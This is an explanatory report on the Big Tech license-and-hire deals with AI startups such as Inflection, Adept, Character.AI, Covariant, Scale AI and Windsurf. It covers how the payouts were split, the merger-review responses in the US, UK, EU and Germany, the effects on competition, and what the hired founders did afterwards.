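# AI founders hired by Big Tech through license-and-hire deals, 2024–2025

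## How did the six deals work, and who was paid?

Between March 2024 and July 2025, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta hired the founders of six artificial intelligence startups without buying any of the startups outright. In five cases, the larger company paid to license the startup's technology and hired its founders and key staff, an arrangement called a license-and-hire deal or reverse acquihire. In the sixth, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI and hired its chief executive.

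The six startups were in different businesses. Inflection, led by Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, made a chatbot called Pi. David Luan's Adept worked on AI that operates ordinary office software. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas ran Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. Covariant, co-founded by the roboticist Pieter Abbeel, built models that control warehouse robots. Alexandr Wang's Scale AI supplied labeled data that other companies use to train models, and Varun Mohan's Windsurf sold an editor in which AI writes code.

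### The license-and-hire deal, step by step

In an ordinary acquisition, the buyer takes over the whole company, including its staff, technology, contracts and debts. Shareholders are paid in proportion to their shares, whether they are founders, investors or engineers. In an ordinary acquihire, the buyer wants the engineers and may well shut the product down, but it still buys the company, so every shareholder gets something. Hutchinson (2026), in *The Rise of the Pracquisition*, attributes this practice to Silicon Valley's social norms. Founders gained more prestige from "selling" a startup than from quitting it, and they wanted their investors to feel fairly treated. Engineers also had a tax advantage, since payment for their shares counts as a capital gain rather than salary.

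In a license-and-hire deal, a large company licenses a startup's technology and hires its founders and chosen staff without buying the startup. The license is usually non-exclusive, so the startup may license the same technology to others. The startup passes most of the license fee to its shareholders, as a dividend or by buying back their shares. The founders and staff who leave often receive very large pay packages from the large company. The startup still legally exists and owns its technology, but it has to find new management.

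Most disputes over these deals arise because the buyer pays in two ways. The license fee goes to all the shareholders, while salary and new stock go only to the people hired. The founders negotiate both with the same buyer at about the same time, and they have an interest in how the money is split between the two.

Hutchinson argues that buyers who mainly want the people still pay for a license to prevent lawsuits. If the whole team walked out, investors could accuse the founders and the board of betraying their duties. A payment for technology lets the board describe the event as a genuine commercial sale. Microsoft told British regulators that it took its Inflection license so that the new employees could use what they knew without risking litigation. Hutchinson also doubts that the startup's right to license its technology to others is worth much once the engineers who built it have gone.

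| Startup, date | Buyer | Reported price | What the buyer got | Who moved | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, March 2024 | Microsoft | $650 million | Non-exclusive license, waiver of legal claims | Suleyman, Simonyan and team | Almost all |
| Adept, June 2024 | Amazon | No agreed figure; investors recovered $414 million | License to its models | Luan, other co-founders, engineers | Much of the core engineering team |
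| Character.AI, August 2024 | Google | $2.7 billion | License to its technology | Shazeer, De Freitas, several key staff | A minority |
| Covariant, August 2024 | Amazon | $380 million to about $400 million | Non-exclusive license to its robotics models | Abbeel and two other founders, some staff | About a quarter |
| Scale AI, June 2025 | Meta | $14.3 billion to $14.8 billion | 49% of the shares | Wang and a few colleagues | A small minority |
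| Windsurf, July 2025 | Google | $2.4 billion | Non-exclusive license | Mohan, Douglas Chen, research staff | About one in seven |

### Inflection, Adept, Character.AI and Covariant

The public learned of the Inflection deal from a message to staff by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot* announced the two founders' new jobs and said that "several members" of the Inflection team had chosen to join them, but it did not mention a license or a price. Six months later, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers, found that Microsoft had hired almost the whole team.

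The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) is the best first-hand account of one of these deals. Besides making job offers, Microsoft signed four agreements. It took a non-exclusive license to Inflection's intellectual property as it stood at the time. It paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claim over the hiring. It increased Inflection's existing line of credit with Microsoft and loosened the conditions on spending it. It also agreed to lend Inflection a team of the people it had just hired, to provide engineering support for a transition period. Sean White became Inflection's chief executive on the day of the announcement, and the company shifted its focus from Pi to selling AI to businesses.

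The CMA removed the sums from its published text. The usual figures, $620 million for the license and $30 million for the waiver, appear in Hutchinson's article, which takes them from an analyst's newsletter. According to the same newsletter, Inflection's first investors got back 1.5 times their $225 million and the later ones 1.1 times their $1.3 billion. Those returns total about $1.77 billion, nearly three times what Microsoft reportedly paid. Inflection may have had a lot of unspent cash to return, or the total may include shares that investors still hold in the remaining company. Hutchinson does not explain the difference, and it seems safest to treat the multiples as rough.

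They do illustrate why later investors tend to do worse. Someone who buys in at the last and highest valuation is counting on a sale well above it, and a return of 1.1 times falls far short. The newsletter puts the later investors' annual rate of return at 14%, which looks better because their money had been tied up for less than a year. Venture funds care about annual rates, particularly when they can reinvest the cash, and this may explain some of the investors' patience.

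According to Hutchinson, Adept's investors got back the $414 million they had put in, while Amazon received a license and hired the co-founders and much of the core engineering team. Adept carried on under new management. Venture investors need a few large wins to cover many failures, so breaking even on Adept would not have helped cover their other losses.

Character.AI stands out for its price of $2.7 billion, a Wall Street Journal figure that both Hutchinson and ETCentric's *Cognition Acquires Windsurf Following Google Licensing Deal* repeat. A rounder figure of $3 billion also circulates, for instance in AIwire's *Cognition AI’s Windsurf Buy Is Part of a Bigger Shift*, which gives no source. Shazeer had worked at Google before, and the Journal described the payment as the cost of rehiring him. Google employees told the newspaper that they did not know what the company would do with the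 licensed technology, which is fairly strong evidence that Google valued the hiring more than the license. Hutchinson adds that Google also invested directly in Character.AI, and the newsletter that gave the Inflection figures puts the investors' return at 2.5 times their money.

Less is publicly known about the Covariant deal than about the other five. Amazon hired three founders and about a quarter of the staff, so most of the company stayed, unlike at Inflection. Amazon did not announce a price. Press reports put it at either $380 million or about $400 million, and the larger figure may just be the smaller one rounded up.

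### Why Scale AI is different

When Meta bought shares in Scale, the existing shareholders received Meta's money and together kept 51% of the company. If Meta paid $14.3 billion and the money was distributed in proportion to holdings, an investor who had owned 10% would have received $1.43 billion and still owned 5.1% of Scale. Hutchinson calls this a "friendlier" version for investors because Meta now gains or loses along with them.

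The value of the retained shares depends on the company, though, and Scale had just lost its chief executive. Garfinkle (2025) reported in *The Windsurf and Scale deals underscore a fragile reality for startup employees* that Scale laid off about 200 people in mid-July 2025.

Garfinkle puts the price at $14 billion and AIwire at $14.3 billion, again without a source, while other accounts put it at $14.8 billion. If accurate, the two more precise figures would value the whole of Scale at $29.2 billion or $30.2 billion. A summary of Meta's second-quarter 2025 results by the software firm VectorShift records $15.1 billion spent on stakes in privately held companies, including Scale. That total confirms the rough size of the payment but is consistent with both $14.3 billion and $14.8 billion.

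### Windsurf: one payout in numbers

Mohan and Douglas Chen, classmates at MIT, founded Windsurf in 2021 under the name Codeium. Its investors had put in $243 million, according to Reuters' *Cognition AI to buy Windsurf, doubling down on AI-driven coding* (2025). In May 2025, Windsurf agreed to negotiate only with OpenAI for a set period over a sale of the whole company for about $3 billion.

The period ended in July without a sale, as an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to Garfinkle (2025) in *OpenAI's $3 billion deal with AI coding startup Windsurf collapses*. One reason was that OpenAI had to share its technology with Microsoft, which sells a competing coding assistant, and Windsurf's team worried about how their product would fit under that agreement. Kruppa, Mascarenhas and Woo, in *Google to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Staff, IP*, attribute this account to two people familiar with the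 discussions.

On Friday, July 11, Google announced that it was hiring Mohan, Chen and some of their research staff. Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025) puts the price at about $2.4 billion, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. Google said it was taking no stake in Windsurf but declined to discuss other terms.

Accounts differ on what the $2.4 billion paid for. Reuters' *Google hires Windsurf execs in $2.4 billion deal* cites a person familiar with the arrangement who described all of it as license fees. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses out as Google hires Windsurf's CEO and top talent*, following The Information, reports that the sum covered both the license and several years of pay for the people hired. The difference could be worth more than a billion dollars in total to Windsurf shareholders who did not get jobs at Google.

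Neither company has published how the $2.4 billion was divided, so this estimate assumes an even split of $1.2 billion for the license and $1.2 billion for pay. About 40 people moved, according to an industry blog post, *What Windsurf's Exit Says About Startup Culture in 2025* (Denny, 2025). Their pay would average $30 million each, spread over several years and presumably tilted toward the founders, who would also collect as shareholders. The license fee would be 4.9 times the $243 million that investors had put in, but their actual multiple would be lower because founders and employees also own part of the company. If the whole $2.4 billion were license fee, it would be 9.9 times the amount invested.

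The next example involves two employees whom Google did not hire. Startup employees typically earn their stock options over four years, and those who leave before the one-year "cliff" get none.

- The first joined three years ago with options on 0.1% of the company and has earned three quarters of them. Her share of a $1.2 billion dividend is $900,000, less what she pays to turn the options into shares. In a $3 billion sale to OpenAI the same options would have brought $2.25 million. The unearned quarter, worth another $750,000, would normally have carried over to the new owner.
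- The second joined nine months ago with options on 0.05%. In the $3 billion sale they would have been worth $1.5 million, to be earned over the following years. From the dividend he gets nothing, because he owns nothing yet.

The holdings are invented, but *Did Windsurf Employees Get Screwed by the Google Deal* (Walker, 2025) described the same mechanism the day after the announcement. Walker works at Carta, which keeps share registers for startups. The license fee is paid to shareholders as a dividend, and options that employees have not yet earned are not shares, so they receive none of it. An acquisition would normally force a decision about those options, but a license does not.

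This seems close to what happened. Carta's update, *Windsurf Vested Employees Will Be Paid Out After All*, concluded that employees with vested shares would be paid but that the position of everyone else was very unclear. It added that most of the staff had not reached the one-year cliff. Maginative's *Cognition Acquires Windsurf After Google's Talent Raid Left it Gutted* says that those who had joined within the year reportedly received nothing from Google's payment. Around 250 people stayed behind, and by Denny's account the company had $100 million in the bank. Carta wondered whether they would divide the money and close the company. An equal split would have given each person about $400,000.

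The reaction was harsher than to any earlier deal. Spenser Skates, who runs the software company Amplitude, told Garfinkle that the founders were like the captain who fled the sinking Costa Concordia. He advised job-seekers to ask founders outright whether they planned to leave.

On Monday, July 14, the startup Cognition, maker of the AI programmer Devin, signed an agreement to buy what remained of Windsurf. The purchase covered its intellectual property, product, trademark and remaining team, according to Windsurf's law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2025). The price is not public. The business had $82 million in annual recurring revenue and more than 350 corporate customers. Cognition promised that every employee would share in the proceeds. It also waived the one-year vesting cliff and accelerated the vesting of options for work already done, so recent hires who had received nothing from Google's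 deal got something from this one.

Three weeks later Cognition laid off 30 of the 200 Windsurf staff and offered the others a buyout, according to TBPN Digest's *Cognition integrates Windsurf acquisition with performance-first culture offer and accelerated equity* (2025), which draws on an interview with chief executive Scott Wu. Anyone who did not want to work nights and weekends could leave with all four years of equity and nine months' pay.

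### What the parties wanted from it

The pressure on the startups came largely from the cost of computing. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes large clusters of specialized chips, and the CMA lists computing power among a developer's biggest costs. Inflection had raised more than $1.5 billion, yet one party, whose name the CMA withheld, described difficulty keeping Pi good enough to compete with the leading models. Microsoft could fund the team's continued work on consumer AI. *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, says of these deals in general that startups need cash to build models and buyers want speed and less regulatory risk.

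The buyers were short of people. The CMA observed that AI intellectual property soon loses its value unless the team that built the technology keeps working on it. Microsoft told the CMA that it had no use for a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark because it already had its own assistant, Copilot. By that account, an outright purchase would have meant paying for things Microsoft did not want. The CMA thought Microsoft's internal documents supported its stated reasons "to an extent" and pointed to some further motives, which the CMA redacted.

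Hutchinson puts more weight on time. Under American law, the parties to a large acquisition must report it to the authorities and wait before closing, and the delay can be long if the authorities object. Penguin Random House agreed to buy a rival publisher in 2020, lost in court nearly two years later, and owed a $200 million breakup fee. A buyer that acquires no controlling stake expects to avoid all of this, although whether it escapes review is a separate legal question. Cognition's purchase of Windsurf complicates the argument a little. It was an ordinary acquisition signed in three days, so lawyers can evidently draft a merger agreement quickly when they have to. A company as large as Google mostly avoids the wait between signing and closing, and the risk that a regulator blocks the deal in the meantime.

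The investors mostly went along with the deals because they had little bargaining power. Founders can quit, California law gives employers little power to stop them from joining a competitor, and a startup without its founders may be worth very little. The investors' contracts did not help much, because the usual right to veto a sale does not cover a license. Hutchinson suggests that investors now ask for a veto over any transaction with the economic effect of a sale, or for the right to hold an auction when someone proposes a license-and-hire deal. They could also demand more than the customary guarantee of getting their money back before other shareholders receive anything. The boldest suggestion is that investors claim a share of whatever the founders go on to earn elsewhere, as Hollywood agents do with their clients' earnings.

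## Did the deals escape merger review?

The deals largely escaped merger review in the United States. US authorities reportedly looked into at least three of the six, but they have announced no ruling on any of them. The British, German and EU authorities all examined the Inflection deal and concluded that it was a merger, but none of them stopped it. The British authority thought Inflection was too weak a competitor for the deal to significantly harm competition, and the German and EU authorities found that they had no power to act.

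### What American law requires companies to report

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to report large acquisitions to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before closing them, a step called premerger notification. The threshold is $133.9 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026), and the reported prices of all six deals were well above that. Price alone does not trigger the duty to report. The Act covers purchases of assets, voting securities and controlling interests in unincorporated businesses, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026), so whether a deal must be reported also depends on what the buyer gets.

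- An exclusive license generally counts as buying an asset, because the owner gives up the right to use the technology or license it to anyone else.
- A non-exclusive license does not count, because the owner keeps both rights.
- Hiring does not count either, since an employment contract is not a purchase of assets or shares.
- Non-voting shares fall outside the Act for as long as they carry no right to elect directors. Press reports described Meta's 49% of Scale AI as non-voting, which would explain how a purchase of more than $14 billion could avoid a filing.

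On a literal reading, then, a company can pay $650 million for a non-exclusive license and hire nearly everyone who built the technology without notifying the authorities. Hutchinson traces the gap to an old assumption that legal control of a company and practical control of its business go together. That used to be true so reliably that testing for legal control was enough.

Under an FTC regulation, the authorities must disregard any device that the parties used "for the purpose of avoiding" notification, and apply the law to the substance of the deal. But purpose is hard to prove. A buyer with a believable commercial reason for not buying the company itself, as Microsoft said it had with Inflection, can argue that avoiding review was a side effect.

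Regulators can also challenge a deal that did not require notification if it may substantially reduce competition. This is much harder once the deal is done, because a court can hardly order engineers back to their former employer the way it can order a company to sell a factory.

### Britain: when a team counts as a business

British merger law applies when two "enterprises" come under common ownership or control. An enterprise is all or part of the activities of a business, so it need not be a company. The UK Supreme Court explained the limits in a 2015 case about the ferry operator SeaFrance. A firm that buys equipment and hires staff on the open market has acquired only "bare assets", which merger law does not cover. A buyer has acquired an enterprise if the assets were already working together, their combination gives the buyer something it could not have assembled piece by piece, and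 the old activity continues to some degree.

Microsoft argued that it had acquired only bare assets. Each Inflection employee had resigned and accepted an offer individually, and no offer depended on how many colleagues accepted theirs. Inflection still owned Pi and could license its technology to anyone.

The CMA was not persuaded that the moves were a series of private decisions, partly because Microsoft's job offers were conditional on Inflection and its shareholders first agreeing not to sue over the hiring. Nearly the whole team then moved, and Inflection needed help from some of its former staff to keep operating. Microsoft gained a team that already shared projects and ways of working and could start on its products immediately. The CMA added that the team and its know-how would have been an enterprise even without the license. That reasoning could well apply to a smaller group, such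 as the one in seven Windsurf employees who went to Google, because part of a business can count as an enterprise. But the CMA did not have to decide in the Inflection case how small a group could qualify.

The deal also had to be big enough for the CMA to review. Inflection's British revenue was too low for the turnover test, so the CMA used an alternative that requires the merged businesses to supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK. Their share of visits to chatbot websites in February 2024 was between 60% and 70%. Almost all of that was ChatGPT, which the CMA attributed to Microsoft because of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. Copilot and Pi had at most 5% each, so without ChatGPT they would have fallen far short of 25%. The CMA has wide freedom to choose another measure, but it might have struggled to claim jurisdiction over a buyer with no such partner.

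The CMA cleared the deal on September 4, 2024. Pi ranked tenth of 14 chatbots by visits from Britain, and its share stayed roughly flat in early 2024 while visits to many of its rivals grew. Inflection had promoted Pi's emotional intelligence, but competitors told the CMA that they did not see this as much of a threat, and the CMA thought they could copy the features if users came to value them. Businesses that had considered Inflection's underlying models could not name anything that made the models more attractive than the alternatives.

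In May 2024 the CMA found that it could not review Microsoft's deal with the French developer Mistral under British merger rules (Linklaters, *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships*). Microsoft's stake would be below 1%, and its other agreements did not make Mistral dependent on it.

### The EU and Germany: a merger they could not review

The European Commission (2024) also considered the Inflection deal a merger (a "concentration" in EU terms). Microsoft had obtained everything it needed to take over Inflection's position in AI models and chatbots, and Inflection had announced a move into a different business. The Commission saw this as a structural change in the market.

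The European Commission considered Microsoft's deal with Inflection a concentration, the EU's legal term covering mergers and acquisitions, but the deal fell below the EU's notification thresholds. The Commission therefore turned to a rule that lets national authorities refer smaller mergers to it, and seven member states referred the deal. On September 3, 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about Illumina and Grail that a country cannot refer a deal it has no power to review under its own law. All seven states withdrew their requests, and on September 18, a day before its deadline, the Commission announced that it would take no decision. Its view of the deal is an official statement, but it never became a ruling that Microsoft could appeal.

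The Dutch authority (ACM) was one of the seven. It had worried that Microsoft was removing an innovative newcomer. Its *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft* calls for a power to "call in" selected small deals and says Inflection's user base had grown substantially in a short time. That is hard to reconcile with the CMA's figures, though most of the growth may have come in 2023, soon after Pi's launch. In any case, the CMA had usage data from the companies, while the ACM never carried out a full investigation.

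Under a rule designed for valuable startups with low revenues, Germany can review a deal worth more than €400 million if the target has substantial operations in the country. The Bundeskartellamt's *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024), published on November 29, concludes that Microsoft's hiring and the license amounted to a de facto takeover worth more than that. But Pi had too few German users, so the authority closed the case. The deal did not meet the ordinary turnover test either, although the law firm Clifford Chance (2024) presumes that the authority counted all of Inflection's turnover.

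Andreas Mundt, the authority's president, has since proposed lowering the threshold to €300 million and counting a target's potential future operations in Germany, according to the law firm Noerr. Only the second change could have affected the Inflection deal, because its price already met the existing threshold.

### The American inquiries

The US record is less complete, and nearly everything known about individual inquiries comes from press reports. The table includes Nvidia's later deal with the chip designer Groq because it led to the most recent reported inquiry.

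| Deal | Authority and date | Outcome | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Inflection | CMA, September 2024 | A merger, cleared | Formal decision |
| Microsoft–Inflection | European Commission, September 2024 | A concentration in its view; no decision | Official statement |
| Microsoft–Inflection | Bundeskartellamt, November 2024 | A merger, but outside its powers; case closed | Official statement |
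| Microsoft–Inflection | FTC, reported June 2024 | None announced | Press report |
| Amazon–Adept | FTC, reported July 2024 | None announced | Press report |
| Google–Character.AI | Justice Department, reported May 2025 | None announced | Press report |
| Nvidia–Groq | Justice Department, reported September 2026 | Open when reported | Press report |

The FTC reportedly asked whether Microsoft and Inflection had designed their deal to avoid review. Inflection's chief operating officer answered that the company was wholly independent and that Microsoft had "no investment" in it. But the CMA records that Microsoft took part in Inflection's earlier funding rounds. Both statements can be true only if Microsoft had given up its shares before the officer answered.

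The Adept inquiry was informal and followed a letter from three senators. The Justice Department was reportedly examining whether Google's deal with Character.AI broke antitrust law and whether Google had structured it to escape scrutiny. A whistleblower made a similar allegation to US authorities about Amazon's deal with Covariant. No public finding supports or rejects the whistleblower's allegation.

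Hutchinson writes that the FTC's two inquiries appear to have stalled after the change of administration in January 2025. She cites a news article from August 2024, before the election, so her claim is probably an inference from the lack of news, though it may still be right.

The FTC's new leadership took up the subject a year later. On January 15, 2026, commissioner Mark Meador warned companies against "creative deal structures" and noted that the agency could examine talent deals without a merger filing. The next day, chairman Andrew Ferguson said in an interview that the agency was "beginning to examine" them (Bloomberg, *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says*, 2026). He did not think one rule could fit every case but said the agency might issue new guidance. The law firm Mintz (2026) doubted that enforcement would necessarily follow, given the administration's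 generally deregulatory approach to AI.

In a letter of February 4, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal called the Scale AI, Windsurf and Groq deals "de facto mergers" and urged the FTC and the Justice Department to block or reverse any that broke the law. They also cited a warning by FTC staff that AI partnerships could lock in the dominance of large companies. That warning came from an FTC (2025) study of cloud companies' investments in AI developers and was not specifically about license-and-hire deals.

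By June the FTC was still studying the problem. Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the agency had gotten better at learning of these deals before they closed, and that it had asked about them in a public request for information on premerger notification. He also told companies that they no longer needed the workaround: "You get a fair shake at the commission." This assumes that companies mainly feared unfair delay, but a buyer that expects to lose a fair review, or cannot wait for one, still has a reason to avoid it.

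### Nvidia and Groq

The largest deal of this type came after the six, in December 2025, when Nvidia took a non-exclusive license to Groq's technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, its president, Sunny Madra, and other staff. Groq designs chips for inference, which means running trained models. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) gives the price as $17 billion, while the senators put it at $20 billion. In September 2025, Nvidia had agreed to pay over $900 million to license the networking technology of another chip startup, Enfabrica, and hire its chief executive.

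On September 9, 2026, the New York Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia had structured the Groq deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny. The department had opened the inquiry soon after the deal was announced and had sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Nvidia replied that the deal showed how the American system rewards entrepreneurs and benefits consumers. In *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, Stanciuc (2026) points out that this reply defends the deal's result but doesn't explain why Nvidia chose the structure. She also expects the government to have a hard time making its case, because a non-exclusive license does not transfer control and Groq still exists.

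Reportedly, the department could seek a fine but is unlikely to try to unwind the deal. The maximum penalty for failing to notify was $53,088 a day in 2025, so a full year's violation would cost at most about $19 million, roughly a thousandth of what Nvidia paid. A company that wants to close a deal quickly might reasonably accept that risk.

### Did competition suffer?

Avoiding review does not harm customers if the authorities would have approved the deal anyway. Critics therefore need to explain how the deals harmed competition, and Meador offered an explanation in his January speech. He cited a December 2025 report's argument that firms may hire talent "not to utilize it productively but to preempt rivals from accessing it". Economists call this talent hoarding.

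A large company can outbid a startup for a team that would create more value at the startup, even if the two companies do not compete. As an invented example, suppose a team would create $300 million of value at its own startup and $200 million at a large company, A. If A's main rival hired the team instead, A would lose $250 million in profits. A would then pay up to $450 million for the team, $200 million for its work and $250 million to keep it from the rival. The startup could offer at most $300 million, so the team would go to A and create $100 million less value. This result depends on the rival being a real threat to hire the team.

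Windsurf fits part of this pattern, since Google hired its leaders just after OpenAI's attempt to buy the company had failed. But ordinary competition for good engineers would look much the same from the outside. The CMA's evidence on Inflection suggests that Microsoft was not hoarding staff, because the team went straight to work on Microsoft's consumer AI and continued at least some of its old plans there. Ferguson also thinks that AI companies are more likely to buy technology to improve their products than to eliminate a rival. He told MLex that he was ready to act if documents showed otherwise.

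Defenders of the deals reply that the startups could not have afforded to train frontier models for long, and that by joining a larger company their teams could at least strengthen a challenger to the market leader. When Adept announced its deal, it said its original plan would have required devoting much of its attention to raising money. Character.AI stopped training its own large models after its deal, also citing the cost. In August 2024, Inflection announced a limit on free use of Pi to reduce the load on its chips.

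These later histories cannot settle the argument, because a startup that loses its best people will struggle whether or not it was struggling before. Inflection is the best-documented case, and the CMA found that it would have had serious difficulty winning customers. But no one asked the CMA to assume that Inflection would have failed without the deal. Microsoft would have had a strong reason to say so if the company had been close to collapse, since a merger with a failing business is much easier to defend. It seems more likely that Inflection could have survived for a while as a minor competitor, or found another buyer.

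Adept and Covariant provide weaker evidence. Both stayed in business after losing their founders, but they are private and publish no accounts, and their survival alone is little reason to think they still compete with anyone. It does help the buyers legally, because they can more easily deny that a merger took place if the remaining company has staff and a plan. Hutchinson expects more scrutiny if the remaining companies stop operating in good faith.

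Scale AI suffered the clearest damage. It had sold data to competing AI developers, many of which did not want a supplier half-owned by Meta. Google, its largest customer, cut ties, and others followed. According to the senators' letter, Scale ended work with 500 contractors on top of the July layoffs, and by December 2025 it was dealing with pay cuts and lost customers. Still, antitrust law protects competition rather than individual companies. Google and the other customers presumably took their business to Scale's rivals or did the work themselves, so the market for training data may be no less competitive than before.

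The argument about strengthening challengers works best for Microsoft's Copilot, which had a tiny share of British chatbot visits compared with ChatGPT. It looks weaker if one groups OpenAI with Microsoft, as the CMA did. The argument does not work for Nvidia's deal with Groq, because Nvidia already dominates the market for chips that train AI, and Groq was developing an alternative for inference, which McKinsey expects to make up more than half of AI computing by 2030.

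## What have the founders done since?

Defenders of the deals argued that the founders could build stronger AI inside a large company than at a startup short of money. The results are mixed so far. Wang and Abbeel have risen to lead the main model-building efforts at Meta and Amazon, and Suleyman took on the same role at Microsoft after giving up responsibility for its assistant, Copilot. Luan left Amazon in February 2026, and Shazeer left Google that June. Less is known about what Simonyan, De Freitas and Mohan are doing now.

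### Microsoft

Suleyman joined Microsoft in March 2024 as chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, which ran consumer products including Copilot. Simonyan became its chief scientist. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI limited their work by barring the company from doing its own research toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person at most cognitive tasks. The contract also capped the computing power Microsoft could use to train a model, according to Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*.

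Microsoft had hired almost all of a team that trained large models, but for about a year and a half that team could not train the largest ones. This makes more sense if Microsoft mainly wanted the team for its consumer products, as it told the UK's Competition and Markets Authority. Microsoft still built some models of its own, and in August 2025 it opened one, MAI-1-preview, to public testing.

The restrictions ended in 2025. That November, Suleyman formed a team, with Simonyan as chief scientist, to work toward superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across most or all intellectual work. The team included the Inflection group and researchers Microsoft had hired from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn that Microsoft would need several years to become fully self-sufficient at the frontier. He would not say how many chips the team had.

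Suleyman stopped running Copilot in March 2026. He and Nadella told staff in *Announcing Copilot leadership update* that Microsoft was merging the consumer and business versions under Jacob Andreou, who had run product and growth in Suleyman's division and now reports to Nadella. Suleyman would focus on models, with five years to deliver "world class" ones and make Microsoft's AI services cheaper to run.

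The two men said they had planned the change for a while. The technology news site GeekWire described it as a narrowing of Suleyman's role, and both accounts may be right. Copilot had not become popular with the public. GeekWire cites estimates that give it a low-single-digit share of chatbot use worldwide, and the CMA had put it at 5% or less of British chatbot visits just before Suleyman arrived. The two measures differ, but they give little sign that Copilot's share grew much in his two years. The business version had 15 million paying users, about 3% of the customers who could have bought it, though that reflects other executives' work more than Suleyman's.

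Microsoft's own models have had less impact than Amazon's or Meta's. In *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*, Herrera (2026) described Microsoft in December 2026 as having aimed its models at specific uses such as transcription. Amazon included no Microsoft models in a comparison of 13 leading models it published that month. But it left out Google's models too, so the omission is weak evidence about quality. Suleyman was also less than a year into a five-year plan.

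### Amazon

As Amazon's vice president of Autonomy, Luan opened the AGI SF Lab in San Francisco in December 2024 with the people who had come from Adept, about 66% of the startup's staff according to The Robot Report. In *Amazon opens new AI lab in San Francisco*, Luan and Abbeel, then an Amazon Scholar working on robotics, promised a lean team with a lot of computing power per person and the freedom to pursue risky long-term research.

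The lab's first major release was Nova Act, a model and toolkit for building agents that carry out tasks in a web browser by clicking and typing. Amazon unveiled it in March 2025 and made it generally available in December. By then, Amazon (2025) was reporting 90% reliability on workflows that early customers had built. How useful that is depends on the job, since a company that runs a workflow 1,000 times a day would still have about 100 failures to find and fix. Nova Act's customers included the car rental company Hertz and the password manager 1Password.

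Luan announced his departure in February 2026. In a post quoted by GeekWire, he wrote that AGI was "so close" that he wanted to spend all his time teaching AI systems new capabilities. He said he was leaving "to cook up something new" but did not name it.

By then, four of the five Adept co-founders who had joined Amazon had left, and only Kelsey Szot remained. Erich Elsen left after four months and went to the data company Databricks. Augustus Odena and Maxwell Nye left after about a year, and both ended up at Meta. Luan wrote that Adept's technology and people now drive the work on computer-using agents at every major lab. If that is even roughly true, Amazon's competitors got much of the benefit of the team it paid to bring in.

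Amazon closed the San Francisco site in July 2026, as part of wider layoffs in its AGI organization. The lab had grown to about 80 people at its peak, and GeekWire reports that more than a dozen of the Adept hires had already left. A week later, news broke that Amazon was winding down most of the Nova model family it had launched in late 2024. *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) lists the high-end Premier and Omni models, a video generator and an image generator. Amazon would stop developing these models but let existing customers keep using them, and it continued to sell Nova Act.

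On December 17, 2025, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, put Abbeel in charge of frontier model research, the team that builds the company's base models. Abbeel had been a Distinguished Scientist in robotics, according to Fortune's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad* (2025). Jassy wrote in a memo, which Amazon published, that Abbeel would also continue his robotics work. Peter DeSantis, a 27-year Amazon veteran who already oversaw the company's chips, took over the AGI organization as a whole.

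In June 2026, DeSantis said that Amazon's models "haven't been at the frontier" and that he hoped to close the gap within a year (Stan, 2026, *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*). The July cuts moved resources to Abbeel's group, which was to have a new model ready for Amazon's re:Invent conference. Amazon was also one of the biggest investors in both Anthropic and OpenAI (The Decoder, *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova AI models*), so it did not depend on Abbeel's success for access to good models.

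The new model, Ergo, came out on December 1, 2026. Amazon credits it to Frontier Model Research, the group Abbeel was leading in July, so it is reasonable to treat Ergo as the main product of his time in charge. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, the numerical values learned in training, and uses 55 billion of them at a time to reduce computation. It is open-weight, so anyone can download those values, run the model on their own machines and modify it.

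Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with closed models and with open-weight rivals, including China's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark Open. The table gives five of the results.

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Muse Spark Open | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (coding) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 56.6 | 75.2 |
| AI SWE (Amazon's own coding tasks) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 28.1 | 85.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's own very long tasks) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 1.2 | 72.6 |
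| Terminal-Bench Science | 21.3 | 35.7 | 1.0 | 70.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA (independent scores) | 70.0 | 73.3 | 49.7 | 76.4 |

According to Gillin (2026), in *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads*, DeSantis told the conference that Ergo came close to the newest closed models but did not quite match them. That is a fair description of its results on DeepSWE, but not on very long tasks, where the best closed model scored more than three times as high.

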